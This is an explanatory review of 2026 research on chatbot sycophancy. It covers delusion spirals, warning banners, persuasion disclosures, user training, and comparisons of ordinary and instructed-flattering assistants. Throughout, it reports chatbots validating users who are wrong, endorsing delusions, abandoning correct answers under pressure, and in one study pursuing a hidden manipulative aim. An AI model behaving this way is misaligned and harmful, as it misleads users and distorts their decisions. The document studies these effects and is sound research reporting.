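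Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics. A prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing how to gather evidence, even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not. The prosecutor uses a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 29 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this and works out that an incriminated defendant has a 30/59 chance of being guilty, just over half. So she convicts all 59, although only 30 are guilty.

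The judge reasons correctly and her beliefs are right on average, but that doesn't help an innocent defendant she convicts. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users who correctly anticipate flattery also discount it correctly on average. A user can still be badly wrong in one conversation without having miscalculated.

There is a limit to how often this can happen, though. To move a user from 50 to 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are safe. If vaccines are safe, a user who judges those chances correctly will meet such evidence in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of flattery she considers possible. This limit doesn't protect the trusting user, because she misjudges the chances. Although 1 in 99 is a low risk for a single user, it could still mean many misled people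 among the hundreds of millions who use chatbots.

### Do people reason like this?

Some real people suspected flattery and spiralled into delusion anyway. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued. However, these cases became known because they went badly, and users who grew suspicious and stopped would not have made the news.

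The simulated rates of spiralling should not be read as forecasts. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate, from tests with medical and mathematical questions, that current models flatter in 50 to 70 per cent of replies. Batista and Griffiths note that in the same tests, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. The simulated user also starts by giving an outlandish belief a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is very high. If she had started at one in a million, she would have needed about 46 more reports for it than against it, rather than 12.

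Chandra and colleagues argue that because an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised if people are too. But people have protections that the simulated user lacks. They can read a newspaper or ask a doctor, and some are too stubborn for a chatbot to persuade.

The models also assume that people become more confident each time someone agrees with them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiment, 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's verdict. When they were at least 90 per cent sure and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than one percentage point on average. When they had put the chance at 10 per cent or less and the AI said "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8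 per cent.

The AI's agreement stopped having a measurable effect once participants thought it 62 per cent likely that the person was over 21. Bayes' rule would barely move people who were already almost sure, but given the AI's accuracy, it would have raised these participants' estimate to about 82 per cent if the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Some of the agreement, though probably not all of it, was redundant because the AI had judged the same photograph. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was hardly changed how they responded.

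If people treat a chatbot's agreement in the same way, the woman with the café idea might stay near 60 per cent instead of climbing to 95. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI in this experiment gave only a verdict on each face, while the assistant gives her a new reason every time. Participants in the number puzzle did get new examples, and became only 5 to 10 points surer. In both experiments, contradiction moved people much more than agreement did. The main harm may therefore be that people never hear disagreement, as with advice on personal conflicts.

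A suspicious user also has to learn how accurate the assistant is, and people seem to do this slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. They also carried those beliefs into the next task. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. So a user who has found an assistant reliable on grammar may trust its opinion of her café more than she should.

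Working out what the assistant has left out is harder still. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke studied how people form beliefs when a source tends to pass on information that matches what its audience already thinks. Many participants used only the information they saw, as if it were a fair sample. The working-paper version suggests that many of them did not even think of the missing information. These participants resemble the trusting user more than the suspicious one.

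Users who check may check the wrong replies. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best by making the model flatter users on some questions.

The best evidence from real conversations comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI model labelled 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then tested whether earlier messages helped to predict later ones. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbots only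 echoed their users.

This supports the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, but it does not prove that the chatbots caused anything, because something else could have affected both sides of the conversation. Testing for cause with an experiment to induce delusions would be unethical. The 19 people donated their chats because they believed chatbots had harmed them, so those chats are weak evidence about ordinary users.

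The simulated chatbot responds only to what the user has just said, but the strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found in the chats was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. Users had a strong effect on the next reply, but it faded quickly, while a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to go on endorsing it. That would make flattery harder to detect by the simulated user's method. If the chatbot keeps endorsing a belief when she begins to doubt it, its replies no longer follow her opinions, and she could easily mistake it for an independent source.

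## Warning users about flattery: trials of 2026

In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a user who expected flattery was much less likely to end up believing something wildly false than one who trusted the chatbot. A notice on the screen is probably the cheapest way to make real users more suspicious, and researchers tested several in 2026. Warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not clearly change their judgments. Warnings about chatbots that try to persuade people worked better, and some halved the chatbot's influence.

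### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a trial with 2,610 people who had been through a dispute, such as one over leaving somebody out. Each person discussed their dispute for eight turns with a flattering version of GPT-4o like the one Cheng and colleagues had used.

About a quarter of the participants saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as AI and warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

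The mildest banner made no detectable difference to any outcome. The table shows how far the other two groups differed from the group with no banner, as effect sizes (d). For the two outcomes about the dispute itself, it also gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data:

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
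| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

People who saw an explicit warning discounted the chatbot a little, but they did not feel significantly less in the right and were not significantly more willing to apologise or make things better. Mentioning the harms in the warning banner added little, although people who saw that version also rated the quality of the replies lower (d = 0.14).

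Neither warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Someone shown a notice throughout the chat that the chatbot validates people who are wrong could still feel about as validated as someone shown no notice.

*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) studied political discussions. According to the banner trial's researchers, it too found that warning labels did not stop a flattering chatbot from making people overconfident.

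### How firm the negative result is

A trial can miss a real effect, so the researchers decided in advance to conclude that a warning didn't help only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. They chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about.

By this rule, most of the results for the explicit warnings are inconclusive. A warning helps if it makes people feel less in the right, and the intervals include reductions as large as 0.19 for one warning and 0.20 for the other. For willingness to repair, the shorter warning's interval includes an increase as large as 0.17. Only the longer warning's result for willingness to repair meets the standard, since its interval stops at 0.09. The paper accurately states that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence, but the data don't fully support its title.

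The contrast between opinions and judgments is also less sharp than it looks. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These drops are almost the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The contrast is clearer for moral trust, which fell about twice as much as people's sense of being in the right.

Every participant used the flattering chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much of flattery's effect a warning removes. A reduction of 0.09 is about 15 per cent of the gap between flattery and disapproval in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment (a d of roughly 0.6), but much of that gap probably came from the disapproval. If flattery raises the feeling of being in the right by only 0.2 compared with a neutral chat, the same reduction would remove nearly half of its effect. If flattery mostly leaves people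 as sure as they already were, there is little effect for a warning to reduce.

### Why a warning might change opinions but not judgments

One of the researchers' three possible explanations is that a warning affects what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The trial's results fit this, since that feeling did not change. But the reasons a flattering chatbot gives may matter more, as one-sided facts did in Rathje and colleagues' political chats. If the chatbot points out that the sister had cancelled twice before, a user who distrusts it still has that point to think about.

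Alternatively, users may believe the warning but think it applies to other people, which would be an example of the third-person effect. The banner's wording makes this easy, because a user can accept that the chatbot would validate her even if she were wrong and still be certain that she was right.

The remaining explanation is that a warning makes people wrongly think they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. This explanation fits the results less well, because people who saw the explicit warnings trusted the chatbot less and said they were less likely to return to it.

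Research on human flattery, particularly Chan and Sengupta's experiments with a shop's leaflet, suggested that a warning would change what users say about an assistant more than how the flattery affects them. The results for trust lean that way. By the same reasoning, warned users should still have wanted to come back, but they were slightly less inclined to. However, the banner trial tested only part of the prediction. It recorded what people said just after a chat, which is a considered opinion, and did not measure their quick reactions. It also did not follow people up, and the leaflet's effect had shown most clearly three days later.

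### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Other trials of 2026 used chatbots that tried to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. The chatbot argued against the participant's opinion, but if that opinion was near the middle of the scale, the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random.

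Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and "may present information in a biased or selective way". On average, this kind of warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48 per cent, with a confidence interval from 37 to 60 per cent. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further significant difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

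Pooled across the experiments, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, which sounds smaller than the percentage does. Orchinik and Rand could detect a difference that small partly because they asked for people's opinions both before and after the chat. The banner trial measured only afterwards how far people felt they were in the right, so it would have had more trouble detecting a small benefit.

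Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it was to argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

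The AI label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did contain new information, and participants who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder.

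In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings about manipulative tactics, including flattery. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. One group used an ordinary chat window. The other used an interface called DISARM, which labelled manipulative messages during the conversation, highlighted the manipulative wording, and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. People who used DISARM moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim. They also considered its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

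In an earlier round of interviews, one person who tried a prototype said they had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and that the labels made this clearer. Others ignored a side panel listing every tactic used so far because it had too much information. People had little interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious.

DISARM labelled flattery in the message where it occurred, while the banners only warned that it might occur. That could be why DISARM worked better, but the trial does not isolate the effect of labelling flattery, because DISARM also labelled other tactics and revealed the hidden aim. An ordinary assistant that flatters because of its training has no such aim to reveal.

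### Why flattery may be harder to warn against

People may use a warning more readily against a message they dislike, as players in the early computer experiments did with random criticism. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants heard arguments against their own opinion, so the warning gave them a welcome reason to reject those arguments. People may use a warning about flattery less readily because they want to believe the flattery.

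But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results count somewhat against this explanation. Their chatbot argued for the same policy whether or not the participant already supported it, and they found no significant sign that the disclosure worked less well on supporters. Like users of a flattering chatbot, supporters heard arguments for what they already thought, but the chatbot did not praise them, and their own conduct was not in question.

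Vagueness alone does not explain much about the flattery banners' results. Orchinik and Rand's general warning was also vague, and it worked about as well as the version that revealed which side the chatbot would take.

What people have to do with a warning may matter more. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is trying to change her mind about housing can protect herself by keeping her present opinion. But if a woman is already sure she was right to leave her sister out of a party, and the chatbot agrees, ignoring it leaves her as sure as before. To reach a fairer view, she has to think of her sister's side herself, and the warning doesn't tell her what that is. Smith and colleagues similarly note that learning about manipulation does not tell users how to respond to it.

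A warning's benefit is also harder to detect when the original effect is small. The campaign chatbot moved people by about 13 points, so halving its influence made a difference of more than six points. Flattery moved opinions by less than three points in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, so a trial could easily miss the benefit of a warning that halved this effect.

No published trial appears to have put the same warning above a flattering chatbot and a persuasive one. To compare the two fairly, researchers would also need a neutral chatbot and people's opinions from before the chat to calculate what share of each effect the warning removed.

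### Training users

Training can go further than a warning by teaching people to ask for the criticism that a flattering assistant leaves out. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. They did two survival tasks before the training and two after it. In each task, they ranked items for an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer.

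All 60 participants watched a short video introducing AI and its tendency towards sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general rules for writing clear requests. The other 32 learned how to watch for undue agreement and avoid inviting it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the question, asking for a critical evaluation and requesting evidence.

The assistant's advice depended on what users told it. People who began with a worse ranking got worse advice, and the more of their mistakes the assistant repeated, the less accurate their final answers were. The assistant may not really have been agreeing with users. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model is more likely to reuse words already in the conversation.

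The specialised training only partly changed this. Compared with the general training, it cut by about three-quarters the odds that the assistant would put a user's wrong item at the same position in its own ranking (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the assistant did not repeat fewer of the wrong items overall, and users' final rankings did not become significantly more accurate.

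With only 60 people, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement. It also cannot show whether the introductory video helped, because everyone watched it. On one measure of copying, the group with specialised training scored higher than the other group at the start, so some of its fall may have been a return to normal.

Training users has had more success against persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and pick which of two replies would score higher. The last stage resembles the process that can make assistants sycophantic. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

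The 274 participants then used a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended certain hotels. Those who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of following the chatbot's request or recommendation. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4 to 65 per cent. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video. So the game made people more resistant without making them more distrustful than the video did, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern with the flattery banners.

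Fan and colleagues' chatbots pushed people to do something specific, and people could resist by refusing. No one has run the harder test of whether the game's players would judge their own quarrels more fairly after a flattering chat.

### Disclosure rules

Some laws and bills already rely on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has applied since 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that it requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The banner trial's researchers cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors, as efforts to reduce social and psychological harm.

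Telling users that a chatbot is AI did not detectably reduce its influence in either the banner trial or the British one. Requiring this disclosure may still help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, but it is unlikely to protect anyone from flattery.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suggest requiring disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions, modeled on the EU's rules for political advertising, which make advertisers name their sponsors. This would suit a campaign's chatbot better than a default assistant, which may flatter without being told to. For a default assistant, the nearest equivalent might be a notice that the company has an interest in keeping users, an interest none of the three banners mentioned.

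## Ordinary chatbots compared with more flattering ones, 2026

Most experiments on flattering chatbots, including those that tested warnings, used a chatbot that researchers had told to flatter. Most people use an assistant with no such instruction. It may flatter them less and may also tell them something they did not know. Two studies from 2026 compared an ordinary chatbot with more flattering versions. One measured what people decided after a chat, and the other mainly measured what they thought of the assistant.

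### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University recruited 1,510 American adults for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30 that social scientists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on people's preferences or values, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. The researchers took the set from an earlier paper, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. They also carried out one of each person's decisions, which could change that person's pay.

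After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or nothing, or a substantial amount. A random draw then determined whether they decided straight away or first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one. Each participant did at least three tasks each way. The chats lasted about three minutes and began with an editable, ready-made message telling the chatbot which way the participant was leaning.

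Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and concise. The more flattering one had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

To measure how one-sided the chatbots were, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up and had an AI model record which ones appeared in about 10,000 conversations. On average, 62 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more flattering one. Research assistants who checked a sample of the conversations agreed with the AI model 79 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

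Two of the published chats show the difference. Both participants were deciding how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. One was leaning towards doing more, and the ordinary chatbot pointed out the extra money but also warned that the work might feel longer than expected. This person chose 10 of a possible 20 jobs. The other was leaning towards doing fewer and told the more flattering chatbot that the work seemed tedious. The chatbot replied that this made total sense and never mentioned the money. This person chose 4 jobs.

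### Whether people moved closer together

If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart after a chat than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the two groups' average decisions. They divided each task's gap by the standard deviation of its decisions so they could combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages.

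Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean towards generosity give the stranger $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way give $1.00, with a standard deviation of $1. The gap is 1 standard deviation. If the averages after a chat are $1.90 and $1.10, the gap has shrunk to 0.8 standard deviations, so the decisions have converged by 0.2. If they are $2.10 and $0.90, the decisions have diverged by 0.2.

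In the experiment, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and moved both groups towards the middle by similar amounts. The more flattering chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

The ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings but still made their decisions less extreme. Users of the more flattering chatbot ended up significantly further apart in their decisions than users of the ordinary one, and about the same as if they had not used a chatbot at all. The more flattering chatbot also made people surer that the right decision lay on their own side, which widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations.

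The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who leans towards one will usually choose it. If a chat only made people's choices a little more random, some would switch to the other option, and this would count as convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about which option was right, convergence fell to about 0.14, which was still statistically significant.

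The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even weak evidence of divergence was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

Few specialists expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The survey design may have encouraged the second prediction. Respondents read a definition of sycophancy at the start and made their forecast assuming the chatbot was sycophantic, which drew their attention to the flattery rather than to any useful information the chatbot might provide.

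### A model of users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a mathematical model in which people expect flattery from a chatbot and correct for it, as an employer might discount a glowing reference.

Suppose two people are deciding what share of their savings to put into a stock fund. One starts at 60 per cent and the other at 20, a gap of 40 points. The chatbot estimates that 40 per cent is best but shifts its advice 10 points towards each user's opinion, recommending 50 per cent to one and 30 per cent to the other. If both users expect a 10-point shift, they correct for it and infer that the chatbot's estimate is 40. If each then gives this estimate and their own opinion equal weight, they end up at 50 and 30, and the gap has halved to 20 points.

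In general, the model predicts that

change in the gap = w × [2 × (flattery − expected flattery) − starting gap]

where w is the weight people give to the advice, from 0 to 1. In the example, this is 0.5 × [2 × (10 − 10) − 40], or −20.

Now suppose the chatbot shifts its advice by 30 points, recommending 70 per cent to one person and 10 per cent to the other. If they still expect a shift of only 10, they correct these figures to 60 and 20, which is what they already thought, and the gap stays at 40. According to the model, people in the experiment knew roughly how much an ordinary chatbot flatters and corrected for it, but the more flattering one flattered more than they expected.

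The model gives more optimistic results than the simulations in which even a suspicious user can be badly misled, partly because the model's chatbot always passes on its own estimate in some form. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a flattering reply could omit or contradict all the information the chatbot had.

### Why convergence does not show discounting

The experiment's results fit the model, but people could have produced the same results without expecting any flattery. The model itself shows this. For the two savers, who start 40 points apart, it predicts these final gaps:

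| | Users expect a shift of 10 points | Users expect no shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot shifts its advice by 10 points | 20 | 30 |
| Chatbot shifts its advice by 30 points | 40 | 50 |

The trusting users in the right-hand column also move closer together when the shift is 10 points. They take the recommendations of 50 and 30 per cent at face value. These are shifted towards the users' own opinions of 60 and 20 per cent, but are still more moderate than those opinions.

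Trusting users would produce the whole pattern if the numbers were different. If the ordinary chatbot shifted its advice by 5 points and the more flattering one by 20, the gap between trusting users would shrink to 25 points with the ordinary chatbot and stay at 40 with the more flattering one. People's decisions alone therefore cannot show whether they discounted the flattery.

After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and enjoyable it had been and whether they wanted the same chatbot again. The answers do not show whether anyone thought the chatbot was biased in their favour.

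In the background survey, some participants named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI tools. The chats' effect on their decisions did not differ significantly from the effect on other participants' decisions. If people correct for flattery because they know about it, those who mentioned it should have converged more. This is only weak evidence, because people who name flattery as a drawback may not notice it during a chat, and people might also correct for it out of habit without thinking about it.

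There is better evidence that the ordinary chatbot told people something useful. On tasks with a correct answer, its users' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had no chat. Decisions also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The links with convergence are only correlations, since participants influenced what the chatbot talked about.

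An argument for someone's leaning was also linked to about as large a change in the decision as an argument against it. If people had been suspicious of supportive arguments, those arguments should have counted for less. This does not contradict the model, in which people subtract a fixed amount from the advice as a whole, but it gives no sign that they weighed each argument sceptically.

The data fit two other explanations less well. The more flattering chatbot did not move people closer together than the ordinary one did, as it should have if flattery had annoyed them into rethinking their decisions. Longer chats did not go with more convergence either, so the chats probably didn't help just by giving people more time to think.

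### People who use AI often

Conlon and Schwardmann cite results from frequent users as evidence for their model. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.07 among the 481 who used it less often. Frequent users have had more chances to learn how much chatbots flatter, so they might correct for it better.

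If this were the reason, frequent users should also have converged more than other people when they used the more flattering chatbot. In both rows of the table of the two savers' final gaps, users who expect flattery end up 10 points closer together than trusting users. But the more flattering chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.04 among frequent users and 0.01 among the others. This is evidence against the explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

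Frequent users might instead give the advice more weight, since they rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. The extra weight would change a decision only if the advice differed from what the person already thought. For example, a saver who starts at 60 per cent and takes the advice to be 40 will move further if she trusts the chatbot more, but she will stay at 60 if that is what it seems to advise.

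The model's formula gives the same result. When the more flattering chatbot leaves the gap unchanged, the part in square brackets is zero, so the weight makes no difference. This explanation fits both findings about frequent users. They may have moved closer together with the ordinary chatbot because they trusted it more, rather than because they saw through its flattery.

Frequent and infrequent users may also have differed in education, age or other ways that affected their decisions. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people how much they think a chatbot slants its advice, then check whether people who expect a stronger slant also correct for it more.

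### Small decisions and personal conflicts

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants felt more in the right about a personal conflict after a flattering reply than after a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann had the advantage of a comparison group with no chat, but their participants were making a very different kind of decision.

Most of the decisions had low stakes. The largest bonuses were a few dollars, and participants had usually first heard of the problem a few minutes earlier. Their self-image was rarely at risk either. A woman who planned to put 60 per cent of her savings into a stock fund can change it to 50 without admitting any fault, but if she has left her sister out of a party, changing her mind means accepting that she was unkind. She has also had time to justify what she did, and has good reason to welcome anyone who supports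 her justification.

A chatbot can also explain how tax brackets work when a user asks about a tax bill, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel, which could make ordinary chatbots more one-sided about personal conflicts. In the economic tasks, 38 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning. In the conflicts Cheng and colleagues studied, ordinary models took the user's side about as often as the flattering assistant did.

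The tasks closest to a personal conflict were the moral ones, such as whether to hide bad news from a customer or share money with a stranger. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in these tasks and by 0.16 in the others. Neither the 0.07 reduction nor the difference between the two figures was statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that an ordinary chatbot moderates people's moral decisions, and it did not test how people judge their own past conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on matters tied to people's identity.

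### An assistant that put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain, at Duke University, looked at approval as well as opinions. They created four assistants from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default assistant had no added instructions. Another had instructions to put accuracy first, correct the user directly and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. The mildly flattering assistant affirmed the user before gently raising any concerns. The strongly flattering one had to agree even when it had doubts, and never say the user was wrong.

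The researchers first tested the assistants without human users:

| | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly flattering | Strongly flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct about common misconceptions, after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Cleared both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

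The instructions hardly affected how much the assistants knew, but they strongly affected whether an assistant stuck to a correct answer when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one. The bottom row comes from 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side. In nearly two-thirds of these conflicts, the strongly flattering assistant told both people that they were not in the wrong, compared with about a quarter for the default assistant.

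In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each discussed three policies with one of the assistants, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. The accuracy-first assistant got the worst ratings. The table shows how far below the other assistants it scored on a five-point scale:

| Compared with | Respect for the user's viewpoint | Satisfaction with the conversation |
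|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.78 lower | 0.64 lower |
| Mildly flattering | 0.71 lower | 0.47 lower |
| Strongly flattering | 0.81 lower | 0.52 lower |

On average, people also trusted it 0.52 points less than the default assistant, though they could have taken its criticism as a sign of independence.

Neither flattering assistant scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. But the published gaps imply that satisfaction was, if anything, 0.12 to 0.17 points higher with the default.

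Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap, but note that it does not mean people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy on test questions and approval in policy discussions. Someone discussing a four-day week could not have known that her assistant would have abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Her question also had no agreed answer, so she could not have rewarded the assistant for getting it right.

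The accuracy-first assistant may also have lost approval because of its manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but also to point out flaws without being asked, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the flattering assistants were instructed to be warm. People may have disliked the disagreement, the brusque tone or both, and the study cannot show which. A warm assistant that disagreed just as often might have done better. In Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments did not make a balanced chatbot seem less authentic.

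### Opinions, confidence and drafts

People changed how strongly they agreed or disagreed with the policy in about 37 per cent of the discussions, and this share did not differ significantly between assistants. On average, people became slightly more confident whichever assistant they used, and these changes in confidence mostly did not differ significantly either.

The accuracy-first assistant may have been more likely than the default assistant to create doubt. People's confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6 per cent of those with the default. After adjusting for topic and people's initial views, Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of a fall were about five times as high (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). The test across all four assistants was just short of significance after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056).

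Confidence fell in 3.6 per cent of discussions with the default assistant, 7.0 per cent with the mildly flattering one and 9.7 per cent with the strongly flattering one. Some people may have found unlimited agreement unconvincing, but confidence fell so rarely that the differences could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then revised it with feedback from one of the four assistants. Users of the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly flattering assistant and 9 for the other two. An AI grader scored the emails without knowing which assistant each person had used. All four groups improved by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the quality of their final versions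 did not differ significantly.

Criticism therefore led to longer emails but not clearly better ones. This result may not apply to harder tasks, since nearly two-thirds of the participants described their written English as advanced and so had little to fix in a short complaint. By contrast, the students in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who started with misconceptions, did much worse with a sycophantic chatbot.

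### Whether people want more flattery than they get

Conlon and Schwardmann also found no demand for extra flattery. On five-point scales, people rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Overall, about 65 per cent wanted the same chatbot again, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more flattering one, a marginally significant difference.

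These differences are too small to show that people saw through the flattery. The choice of model affected people's opinions more than the extra flattery did. Running the chatbot on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised its usefulness rating by 0.18 points and the share of people who wanted to use it again by about five percentage points.

The study by Ibrahim and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since most people chose the flattering assistant over the neutral and challenging ones across the topics they discussed. But the researchers had removed GPT-4o's usual validation from the neutral assistant. The study therefore shows that many people prefer flattery to impartiality, but not that they want more flattery than a default assistant gives them.

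All three studies fit a pattern in which approval rises with flattery up to about the level of today's default assistants, then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. They sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as one-sided as the average model, while the more flattering version was much more one-sided than the models on the market. Newer models were not clearly more one-sided than older ones.

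The pattern is less certain for personal problems, which only Ibrahim and colleagues asked about. Default assistants already side with users so often on these problems that researchers would have little room to add agreement, though they could add more praise. Averages can also hide large differences in what people want, such as those among the Reddit users.

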